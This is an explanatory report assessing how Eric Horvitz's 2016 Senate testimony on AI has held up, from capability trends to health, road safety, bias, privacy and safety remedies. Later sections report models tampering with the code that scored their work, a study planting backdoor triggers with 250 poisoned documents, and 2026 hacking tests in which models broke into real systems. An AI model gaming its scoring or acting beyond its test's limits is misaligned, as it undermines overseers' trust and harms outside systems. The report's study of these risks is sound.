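# Eric Horvitz's 2016 Senate testimony on artificial intelligence, and how it has held up

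## What was the 2016 hearing, and what kind of statement did Horvitz make?

On 30 November 2016 Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, Washington, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about artificial intelligence (AI). He submitted a 15-page written statement, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), and then took questions alongside witnesses from a university, NASA and OpenAI, then a small non-profit research company. In the statement he explained what AI was and why it had begun to improve quickly, then discussed its uses, the open research problems, the risks, and the help he wanted from government. The statement shows what a well-placed expert told lawmakers, and what he left out, shortly before AI changed enormously.

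### The hearing

The Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness titled its hearing "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired it, and Gary Peters of Michigan was the senior Democrat. Seven weeks earlier, the White House had published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey of the field with 23 policy recommendations from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch. The senators' staff cited the survey as background in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016).

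The committee announced five witnesses: Horvitz; Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University; Andrew Futreal, a genomics professor at the MD Anderson Cancer Center; Greg Brockman, co-founder of OpenAI; and Steve Chien, who worked on autonomous spacecraft at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Only four seem to have attended. The Computing Research Association's same-day account, *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"*, names all of them except Futreal, and Route Fifty (2016), a news site for state and local officials, also counted four.

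Cruz asked whether the United States would keep its lead in AI over China and Russia and, referring to the *Terminator* films, when Skynet would go online. Senators of both parties took the panel seriously, which Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016) called the hearing's only pleasant surprise.

In the prepared text of his opening remarks, Cruz called this Congress's first hearing on artificial intelligence, without qualification. His staff made a narrower claim in the press release that carried those remarks, the Office of Sen. Ted Cruz's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, which said that Congress had never before held a hearing "focused solely on artificial intelligence". A hearing six months earlier makes Cruz's broader claim doubtful but is consistent with the narrower one. On 25 May 2016 a panel drawn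 from both chambers held the hearing printed as the Joint Economic Committee's *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation* (2016). Most of it concerned jobs and wages, but one witness, Andrew McAfee of MIT, told the members about "artificial intelligence systems, and deep learning" that could beat people at their own games. Cruz and Peters both belonged to that committee. Peters attended and spoke about driverless cars; Cruz is not on the list of those present.

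The Senate Commerce Committee's printed record, *The dawn of artificial intelligence* (2017), includes Horvitz's spoken answers, and reporters quoted parts of them the week of the hearing. His written statement is the better guide to his views because he had time to choose his words.

### Horvitz before 2016

Few people in AI had spent as long as Horvitz thinking about its social consequences. In 2008, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, he convened a panel on where the technology might lead. AAAI asked the panelists to consider, among other things, the prospect of machines with "human-level" abilities or better. Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the panel, reported the results in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). One group of panelists had looked at the near term, another at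 long-term outcomes and a third at law and ethics. They then all met at Asilomar in California, the site of a 1975 meeting on the hazards of genetic engineering.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled a general sentiment at Asilomar that the subject needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings at the time, he recalled, came from outside the field and struck the participants as alarmist. Within five years, by his account, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work.

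The panel led to a permanent project at Stanford University. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), a memo setting out the plan, traced the idea to the 2008–09 panel. The study has an endowment meant to last as long as Stanford does, and it appoints a new panel of experts every few years. The study's first panel published its report, on AI in a typical North American city up to 2030, in September 2016. Horvitz sat on the standing committee that oversaw the report, so he had a new, broad review of the field to draw on when he testified to the Senate.

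He had also just become interim co-chair of the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded in 2016 to develop good practice. The Senate committee listed that title first when it announced him. Horvitz mentioned the Partnership in his opening paragraph but then wrote, "I am speaking today in my role at Microsoft."

### What AI could do in 2016

By 2016 AI was already part of ordinary life, mostly out of sight. It sorted handwritten mail, ranked search results and planned driving routes. In the preceding few years, programs had also become better at recognising speech, faces and objects. The National Science and Technology Council reported that the best program's error rate in a well-known image-recognition contest fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for a person. Microsoft was offering live speech translation in Skype, and Tesla was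 selling cars that used computer vision to help the driver.

Most of this relied on deep neural networks, which are programs built from many layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, combines the results and passes an output to the next layer. A network can have hundreds of millions of these weights, far too many to set by hand, so engineers let the program find them. To make a network that recognises dogs, they feed it photographs labelled by people, score its answers and nudge the weights in the direction that improves the score, repeating this a great many times. Then they test the network on photographs held back from training. If it does well on those too, it has learned something more general than the particular pictures it trained on.

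Horvitz told the senators in a footnote that researchers had developed such networks decades earlier, and that it was surprising, around 2009, how accurate they became with enough data. Faster computers also helped.

The method had odd weaknesses. Researchers could make images that looked like random noise to a person but that a trained network would confidently label as a specific object. Engineers could inspect every weight in a network, but there were too many for them to explain plainly why it had given a particular answer.

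All of these systems were narrow AI, meaning that each did one kind of job. A program that translated Spanish could not also drive a car. General AI means AI that can do many different kinds of task. The council defined it more strictly, as a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, and saw a "broad chasm" between that and anything in existence. It expected no general AI for at least decades and said that most private-sector experts agreed, though a footnote put the full range of expert opinion at anywhere from 2030 to centuries away. Moore, sitting beside Horvitz at the hearing, compared the systems of the time to "idiot savants".

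### How the statement is laid out

After a title page, the written statement has five parts.

| Part | Pages | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Definition, history and "inflection point" | 2–4 | What AI is, its history since 1955, and why progress had sped up |
| Key opportunities | 4–7 | Health care and transport at length; the power grid and education briefly |
| Key research directions | 8–10 | Seven topics, from collaboration between people and AI to tools for programmers |
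| Challenges | 10–14 | Jobs, safety, the ethics of autonomous decisions, fairness, manipulation, privacy, cybersecurity |
| Recommendations | 14–15 | Six bullet points |

The statement spends the most space on challenges, about four pages, which is slightly more than it spends on opportunities. Jobs and safety take up roughly a page each, while manipulation, the use of AI to sway people's beliefs without their noticing, takes up three sentences. Of the 37 footnotes, 14 cite work that Horvitz wrote or co-wrote. That is natural for someone with such a long career, but it means the survey leans towards problems he had worked on himself, such as hospital readmissions and software that times its interruptions to suit the user.

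Horvitz was also speaking for Microsoft, which sold AI products. He named several of them, along with products from Google and Tesla. Microsoft stood to gain from much of what he recommended: public money for research, easier access to government data, and more workers with technical training. His wording on rules was also gentle. He wanted any formal industry standards on ethics to be ones that "do not impede innovation", and he asked for privacy protection "without limiting innovation".

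Commercial interest may not explain all of this. According to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016), every witness wanted the government to spend more on AI research, including the university dean and the NASA scientist, though their own institutions depend on such money. The White House council, which had no products to sell, also advised policymakers to avoid regulation that would slow useful innovation without improving safety or fairness. Horvitz's preference for light regulation was close to the ordinary view in Washington that autumn. Microsoft's interest is a better explanation for any reluctance to propose measures such as binding duties on AI developers, but only a possible one, because a written statement cannot show what its author would have recommended as a private citizen.

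### How to judge it fairly

Most of the sentences in Horvitz's statement are not predictions, so marking each one right or wrong doesn't work well. He chose his verbs carefully, saying that AI "could" save lives, that methods "show promise", and that an area "will require" study. He attached dates to very little of it.

The numbers with future dates are the easiest to check, and Horvitz took all of them from other sources. One estimate was that jobs for computer and information analysts would grow by almost 20 percent by 2024, and another was that two million manufacturing jobs could go unfilled over the next decade. Whoever produced an estimate is responsible for any forecasting error, while Horvitz is responsible for choosing it and describing it accurately.

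Claims about what AI "could" do are harder to judge. Horvitz wrote that AI systems for catching hospital errors "could save tens of thousands of patients per year". If they have not, the technology may have failed, or it may have worked but hospitals never adopted it. Only the first would show that he was wrong about the technology, but he would still be at fault if he knew of an obstacle and left it out. There is some evidence on this point in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), a set of slides from December, the month after the hearing. The slides include a Stanford panel's finding, published in September before the hearing, that the health care field was "structurally ill-suited to absorb and deploy advances". His Senate statement did not convey that the problem was so serious.

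Judging the research directions means asking whether the topics Horvitz picked became important and whether he saw which of them would matter most. He listed seven and did not rank them. A list that long is bound to include some topics that became important, so he deserves only modest credit for including a topic and rather more where he said why it would matter.

Hindsight most distorts judgments about omissions, so Horvitz's should be judged by what an informed person could have known in November 2016. Documents from that year make this standard fairly easy to apply. The White House survey shows what officials were reading. The December slides show what Horvitz himself was thinking about, and they reproduce the topic list from his 2014 memo, in which "Loss of control of AI systems", "AI & warfare" and "Democracy & freedom" each have their own line. None of those topics has a heading in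 the Senate statement. He may have had good reasons, since he was writing for a subcommittee concerned with science and commerce, but he must have known about them.

Horvitz's statements can be awkward to score. For example, in the passage on jobs he cited McKinsey's estimate that "advanced digital capabilities" could add $2.2 trillion to US gross domestic product (GDP) by 2025. This looks like a forecast that anyone can check now that 2025 has passed.

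The estimate comes from the McKinsey Global Institute's *Digital America*, which gives it as "up to $2.2 trillion" a year. Horvitz's testimony gave this upper figure without the "up to." ITIF (2016), a technology-policy think tank, gave the full range as $1.6 trillion to $2.2 trillion, or 6 to 8 percent of the $28 trillion economy that the White House then projected for 2025.

The actual GDP for 2025 does not help test McKinsey's claim, because the claim was about the difference between an economy that made the most of digital technology and one that did not, and only one of those economies can exist. Inflation and a pandemic also changed GDP in the meantime, so a total above or below $28 trillion would be almost no evidence about the effect of digitization. And because McKinsey estimated what *could* happen if businesses adopted the technology fully, slow adoption could explain a shortfall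 as easily as a bad estimate could.

The bigger problem is that the figure was not an estimate of gains from AI. McKinsey's researchers added up gains from three areas: online talent platforms (websites that match workers to jobs), big data analytics, and the "Internet of Things" (machines and appliances fitted with networked sensors). Only analytics overlaps much with AI. Yet Horvitz used the figure directly after writing that few people dispute that AI advances will "create new wealth", so a senator would naturally take it as an estimate of that wealth. At the same hearing, Cruz read out an estimate that did concern AI. The consulting firm Accenture had predicted that AI could double annual growth rates by 2035, though that prediction may be no more reliable. The $2.2 trillion figure still can't be judged true or false, but anyone could have found in 2016 that it did not measure gains from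 AI.

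## How well did it describe where AI was heading?

Horvitz wrote that AI research had produced "an ongoing stream of innovations", many of them unnoticed outside the field. He thought famous victories, such as Deep Blue's win over the world chess champion, had given the public the false impression that AI advances in large jumps. He also thought progress had sped up, describing "a promising inflection" over the previous decade. He attributed it to the growth in data as daily life moved online, more computing power, and better methods for learning and for reasoning under uncertainty.

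Horvitz was describing the past, not making a forecast, but a senator would naturally have taken his account as a guide to what to expect. Six years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model, a deep neural network trained on enormous amounts of text. To most people it looked like the kind of jump that Horvitz had played down.

### Smooth progress can be fast

Researchers now have better ways to check the "stream" description than anyone had in 2016. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures what it calls a time horizon. Its staff pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They then run an AI system on the same tasks and fit a curve for its chance of success, $p$, on a task that takes a person time $t$:

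$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures how hard a task the system can manage, not how long it can keep working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

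On this measure, progress looks fairly smooth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the best models' horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025. It rose from under four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025.

This progress has been smooth but fast. A horizon that doubles every 196 days more than triples each year, and the pace has since risen. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

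Part of the earlier speed-up may come from the tasks used to measure it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A small gain in ability could carry a model across that whole range, and the leading models crossed it between 2023 and early 2025. The doubling time seems more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, though a consistent error in those times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3.

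In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of ability and checked which curve best predicted later results. On three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and first appeared in 2024. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, on which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

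Epoch also combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, five points above the previous best and above the trend for reasoning models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called the jump notable but pointed out it was a single data point.

Even specialists have had trouble judging the pace of progress as it happened. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that progress was perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate, without "any very large jumps". In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought the guess was much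 too low. In November, METR reported 27 hours, close to Cotra's guess, although it had changed the tasks by then.

Horvitz was mostly right that AI would improve steadily, with an occasional change of pace. But he didn't say how fast, and nothing in his account would have prepared a senator for tenfold growth in a year. He had no such measure to offer in 2016, though another witness, Brockman, saw the need for one. Brockman asked the government to monitor and forecast AI progress, because objective measures help people "distinguish real progress from hype".

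Current measures still favour programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, over messier real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the task lengths implied by benchmark trends with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the implied lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

### The research directions

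Of the seven research directions Horvitz listed, unsupervised learning has probably mattered most. In 2016 most systems learned from examples that people had labelled. Horvitz pointed out that toddlers learn about the world without obvious labels. He hoped that researchers might "one day" understand how, so that machines could learn "more efficiently and with less reliance on people".

The answer that worked was to have a network guess the next word, over and over:

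1. Engineers gather a vast amount of text, much of it from the web, and a program splits it into words or pieces of words.
2. The program gives the network the start of a passage, such as "She put the kettle on to make a cup of". The network assigns a probability to every word it knows as the possible next one.
3. The program looks up the word that the writer actually used, "tea". That word is the label, so nobody has to supply one.
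4. The program works out a penalty, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to "tea". A probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6 and a probability of 0.5 only about 0.7. The program then nudges the network's weights to make the penalty smaller.
5. It repeats this across the whole collection of text.

To write something new, the trained network picks a likely next word, adds it to the passage and predicts again.

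A network trained to predict the next word will guess better in a chemistry textbook if it has picked up some chemistry, and better in a computer program if it has picked up some programming. Horvitz and Mitchell, in *Scientific Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field as of February 2024, cite evidence that the pressure to predict well leads networks to form rich internal models of the world, though they say that much about this remains unknown. They also credit the Transformer, a network design that learns which earlier words matter most for the next one, and instruction tuning, which teaches the trained model to answer requests instead of continuing the text.

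That met half of Horvitz's hope. Models did come to rely far less on human labels, although people wrote most of the original text and still write example answers and rate outputs during tuning. But the models do not learn as efficiently as toddlers. They need far more words than any child hears, and Horvitz and Mitchell noted that they could not adapt quickly to new experience as people do. Horvitz deserves credit for explaining why learning without labels would matter, but he did not connect it with language or suggest that it would soon transform the field.

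Combining abilities, which Horvitz called "integrative intelligence", also became central. His example was software that writes captions for photographs. By late 2023 a version of GPT-4 could look at a picture of four objects and explain how to stack them so they wouldn't fall over. However, Google trained its Gemini model on text, images and sound from the start, rather than combining separate skills as Horvitz had described.

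He was also right about large-scale hardware. Researchers found that a language model's prediction errors fall predictably as they increase its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. These regularities, called scaling laws, gave companies a reason to build enormous data centres. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Horvitz's interest in tools for programmers held up too, and the big models became platforms that other developers build on.

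His remaining three directions have a more mixed record. Human-AI collaboration became common once millions of people were talking to chatbots, but designing it well was still an open research problem in Horvitz and Mitchell's 2024 survey. Causal discovery, software that works out causes and not just correlations, has no entry among that survey's research directions.

Learning physical actions had not taken off by then either. According to the survey, robots were still held back by a poor understanding of how objects behave. But under that heading Horvitz had described reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions work best. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this method later drove the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can score each attempt automatically.

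### General AI

Horvitz never discusses general AI in his written statement, and the closest he comes is "integrative intelligence". At the hearing, though, he mentioned the hype around general AI and, as The Register reported, urged people to "reflect and review what's possible".

Two other witnesses went further in writing. Brockman wrote, "We're moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones," and Moore (2016) wrote that deep learning "creates the potential for advancing beyond narrow AI". Both were more cautious when they spoke. Brockman said that general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away", and Moore called current systems "idiot savants" that could only search the space people prescribed for them.

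Brockman's written sentence looks like the best guide to where AI was heading. He meant something fairly modest by a general system, one that had many capabilities, could solve many tasks and could improvise when it ran into trouble. GPT-4 largely fitted that description in 2023. The White House council set a stricter standard, under which general AI would have to match people at all cognitive tasks. No system had met it by November 2026, the earliest date in the range Brockman gave when he spoke. That month Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR's staff asked models to design new AI tests and judged none of the results useful, though they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

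Horvitz's account of progress changed. He and Mitchell called generative AI, which produces text and images, a "second inflection" after the one that deep neural networks had started. They also described sudden jumps in ability, which fit poorly with a steady stream of advances. A model's average prediction error falls smoothly as the model grows, but its score on a particular task can stay low and then rise sharply, and researchers could not predict when this would happen. Both descriptions can be true, depending on whether one looks at the average or at a single skill.

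Horvitz also came to emphasise different causes of AI's progress. In 2016 he gave methods for reasoning under uncertainty, the field in which he made his name, roughly the same weight as neural networks. In their 2024 survey, he and Mitchell attributed the acceleration largely to neural networks. *A Moment in Time for AI* (Horvitz, 2024), a personal essay, describes a "jump" from methods that rested on well-understood principles to networks whose detailed workings are mostly a mystery. Horvitz had tried an early version of GPT-4 in August 2022 and thought it important enough to seek permission to show it, in confidence, to experts in other fields.

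### Did the hospital benefits arrive?

Horvitz called AI "a sleeping giant for healthcare". He expected it to warn of hidden risks, catch errors and help specialists read medical images.

The best evidence on images comes from breast screening. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. For half of them, two radiologists read each scan in the usual way. For the other half, an AI system rated each scan for risk, sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from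 the same trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

Software that warns of patients' risks has a worse record. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested software that hundreds of American hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, the software missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, yet raised alerts on 18 percent of all stays. Given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who wouldn't, it rated the right one as riskier 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The developer had reported 76 to 83 percent. In a footnote on safety, Horvitz warned that systems can meet surprises when they move from the laboratory to the outside world,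 but he did not attach that warning to his hospital examples.

He also expected doctors and AI to do better together than either alone, an idea he called complementarity. He had good evidence for it in 2016. The White House survey described a study of lymph-node images in which a pathologist made errors 3.5 percent of the time, an AI system 7.5 percent, and the two together 0.5 percent.

Stronger AI makes it harder for people and AI together to outperform either alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose and let a randomly chosen half use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The study was small, and written cases leave out much of a doctor's job. But in *When combinations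 of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person performed better alone and to worsen them when the AI did.

None of these studies counted lives saved, so they can't test Horvitz's claim that AI systems for catching errors could save tens of thousands of hospital patients a year.

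### Did the roads get safer?

Horvitz's most specific claim about roads was that warnings, assisted braking and automatic braking could cut serious injuries in rear-end collisions by "nearly 50 percent". The figure came from Kusano and Gabler (2012), *Safety Benefits of Forward Collision Warning*, which simulated 1,396 real crashes as if the car behind had had the technology. In the simulations, moderate to fatal injuries among drivers wearing seat belts fell by 29 percent with warnings alone and by 50 percent with all three features. Horvitz named all three, so the higher figure was the right one to cite, but he didn't mention that it came from a simulation and covered only drivers wearing seat belts.

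Data from real crashes later supported Horvitz's claim. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (Cicchino, 2017) compared police-reported crashes for cars with and without these systems. Cars with both warnings and automatic braking ran into the vehicle in front half as often, and their rate of such crashes with injuries was 56 percent lower. The injury figure includes injuries of every severity, so it is close to Horvitz's claim but does not test it directly.

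Yet total deaths on American roads rose from 37,806 in 2016 to 43,230 in 2021, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. They then fell to an estimated 39,345 in 2024, and early figures for 2025 were lower again. The rise doesn't refute the braking claim, since rear-end collisions cause only a small share of road deaths and many older cars lack the technology. For such reasons, even a successful safety feature can have little effect on the national total within a decade.

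Driverless cars could do more, and the results so far are encouraging. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) found that Waymo's driverless taxis had 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The uncertainty is wide, from 39 to 99 percent, and Waymo, where Kusano now works, was assessing its own product. The company's later figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, put the reduction at 91 percent. But the United States has about one road death for every 80 million miles driven, so even 127 million miles is too few to give a reliable death rate.

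## Which of its warnings came true, and how did it treat loss of control?

Horvitz's warnings are easier to check than his hopes for hospitals and roads, because a single well-documented case can show that a danger is real. They were also easier to get right, because he mostly wrote that some harm was "feasible" or "potential", and most feasible things happen somewhere within ten years. He deserves more credit where he explained how the harm would come about, which he did much better under some headings than others.

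### Bias, manipulation, privacy and cyberattacks

Horvitz's strongest warning was about bias. He explained that a system can go wrong when its makers collect data badly, when the data gets old, or when the system is used on people very unlike those in its training data. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found errors of the kind such a mismatch would produce. The study had three companies' software guess the gender of 1,270 members of parliament from photographs. Microsoft's software made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but got 20.8 percent of darker-skinned women wrong.

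Horvitz's example was software that advises judges on bail. Six months before the hearing, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) had reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, 44.9 percent of black defendants had received a higher-risk score, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Horvitz urged "great caution" about such data but gave the senators no figures.

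The Microsoft face software that Buolamwini and Gebru tested was part of Cognitive Services, which Horvitz had named in his statement as a tool for developers. His example of the "valuable inference tasks" such tools could perform was to "detect emotion in images". In June 2022 Microsoft stopped offering emotion detection to new customers and gave existing ones a year to stop using it. Natasha Crampton, who led the company's work on responsible AI, explained that experts don't agree on what emotions are and that inferences from faces don't carry over well between groups of people. Microsoft withdrew the features that guessed gender and age at the same time. Horvitz's own paragraph on bias gave him reason to doubt emotion detection, but he presented it without a caveat.

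On manipulation, Horvitz wrote only that AI could sway people's beliefs and behaviour without their noticing, and that researchers should study and monitor this. His Senate statement, submitted three weeks after a presidential election, does not mention voting. *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), his earlier memo planning the Stanford study, was more specific, asking what would become of democracy if people built systems to make others "vote differently" by stealth.

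*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that AI can persuade. It measured how the opinions of 76,977 people in Britain changed after they discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a much smaller effect. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Horvitz was worried about hidden persuasion, but the experiment can't show how much of that goes on because the participants knew they were in a study.

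He warned that inferences from "seemingly innocuous data" could threaten privacy. He had said much the same about tweets the year before, according to ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom*. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for facts such as where each person lived and what they earned. A complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", for example, suggests the writer drives in Melbourne. About 85 percent of the time, the best model's first guess matched the answer human labellers had worked out.

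The remedies Horvitz listed do little about this. One was to add noise to data, for which he cited differential privacy. A procedure $M$ has this property if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's records, and any set of results $S$,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[M(D') \in S].$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, the results are nearly the same whether or not your records are in the data. That protects the people whose records a company uses for training. But someone can still use a model trained this way to guess where you live from a comment you post later.

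On cybersecurity, Horvitz foresaw attacks on AI better than attacks by AI. He described "machine learning attacks", in which someone slips false or biased examples into training data, a danger he had also raised in Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), *Rise of Concerns about AI*. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that 250 doctored documents could plant a hidden trigger in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The trigger was a particular phrase that made the model write gibberish. More dangerous behaviour may be harder to plant, but the result undercuts the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data.

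The statement hardly mentions AI as the attacker, which was an omission even by the standards of 2016. In his 2014 memo, Horvitz had given "Criminal uses of AI" its own heading and imagined malware that ran experiments to improve its skills. In August 2016, the defence research agency DARPA had held its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs found and exploited software flaws without human help. *Statement of Greg Brockman* mentioned the contest to the same senators, and The Register reported that Moore told them AI was "available to the bad guys too".

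Horvitz addressed this gap six years later in his testimony to another Senate subcommittee, *Applications for artificial intelligence in Department of Defense cyber missions* (Horvitz, 2022). He expected sophisticated attackers to use AI first and others to follow, though he found "scarce information" on attackers' use of it up to then. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work.

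### The safety remedies

Horvitz's page on safety is more technical. He cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) on the many ways learning systems might do harmful, unintended things. Researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley had published the paper that summer, and Brockman called it a roadmap for safety research. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess because its score depends only on the mess it can see. The robot might also do poor work that its owner has no time to check, or try a wet mop on an electrical socket as an experiment. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

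Gaming a measure of success, like covering up a mess instead of cleaning it, has since become a familiar problem with language models. In June 2025, METR reported that leading models had tampered with the code that scored their work.

Horvitz also wrote that as systems gain autonomy, the values guiding their decisions should be "aligned with the values of people and with greater society", using the word that now names the field of AI alignment. His example was a driverless car weighing the safety of its passengers against that of pedestrians, where the difficulty is choosing the right trade-off. Dietterich and Horvitz's 2015 article had described a different problem, in which a car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible drives at 125 miles an hour. Language models have made this second problem much smaller because they usually understand what people mean, though they don't necessarily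 act on it. Horvitz did not raise the possibility that a system might learn aims nobody intended and hide them.

He proposed several remedies, all from established branches of engineering and computer science. Verification means proving that a program can never do certain things. For a network $f$, a set $X$ of possible inputs and a set $S$ of safe outputs, the claim to prove is

$$\text{for every } x \in X, \quad f(x) \in S.$$

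A proof covers every possible input, unlike testing, which tries only some. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, produced such proofs for networks of 300 units each, built for a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding. Today's language models, with billions of weights, are too large for this, and even if they were small enough, nobody knows how to define the set of harmless answers mathematically. Horvitz also mentioned checking systems as they run, and that idea has spread. Companies use other programs, often language models themselves, to check what a model writes and block some of it. These monitors reduce the risk but don't prove that the model's answers will be harmless.

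He also hoped to extend control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots. A controller chooses its actions so that

$$P(\text{the system stays safe}) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of failure that engineers will tolerate. They can calculate this for a car because they know how cars move and can model the errors of its sensors. They have no such equations for a language model writing software or talking to a customer. Horvitz was also clear that such guarantees last only while "assumptions and learnings about the world hold".

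Fail-safe design carries over best to AI. Engineers assume that some part will break and design the system so that the failure does little harm, as when a snapped cable causes a lift's brakes to clamp. For an AI system that acts on its own, this means giving it few permissions, no network connection unless the job needs one, and an off switch that doesn't rely on the system to shut itself down. Engineers can do all of this without understanding what happens inside the neural network.

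The hardest problem on his list was "unknown unknowns", situations missing entirely from the designers' picture of the world. Dietterich and Horvitz had suggested using a second process to monitor a system for departures from its designers' intentions. They also wanted systems to detect when they should stop and "ask for directions". Language models are well equipped to ask, but getting them to detect when they should is harder.

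### Tests that reached the real world

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies found that their models had failed to stop in this way. Anthropic had been testing Claude's hacking skills with exercises in which the model had to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. Claude was told that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. When Claude's search led it to real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise.

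Anthropic discovered this by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later counted four incidents and found no others as serious. Meta also reported a case. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credited the companies for coming forward but pointed out that nobody outside them could have discovered or checked what had happened.

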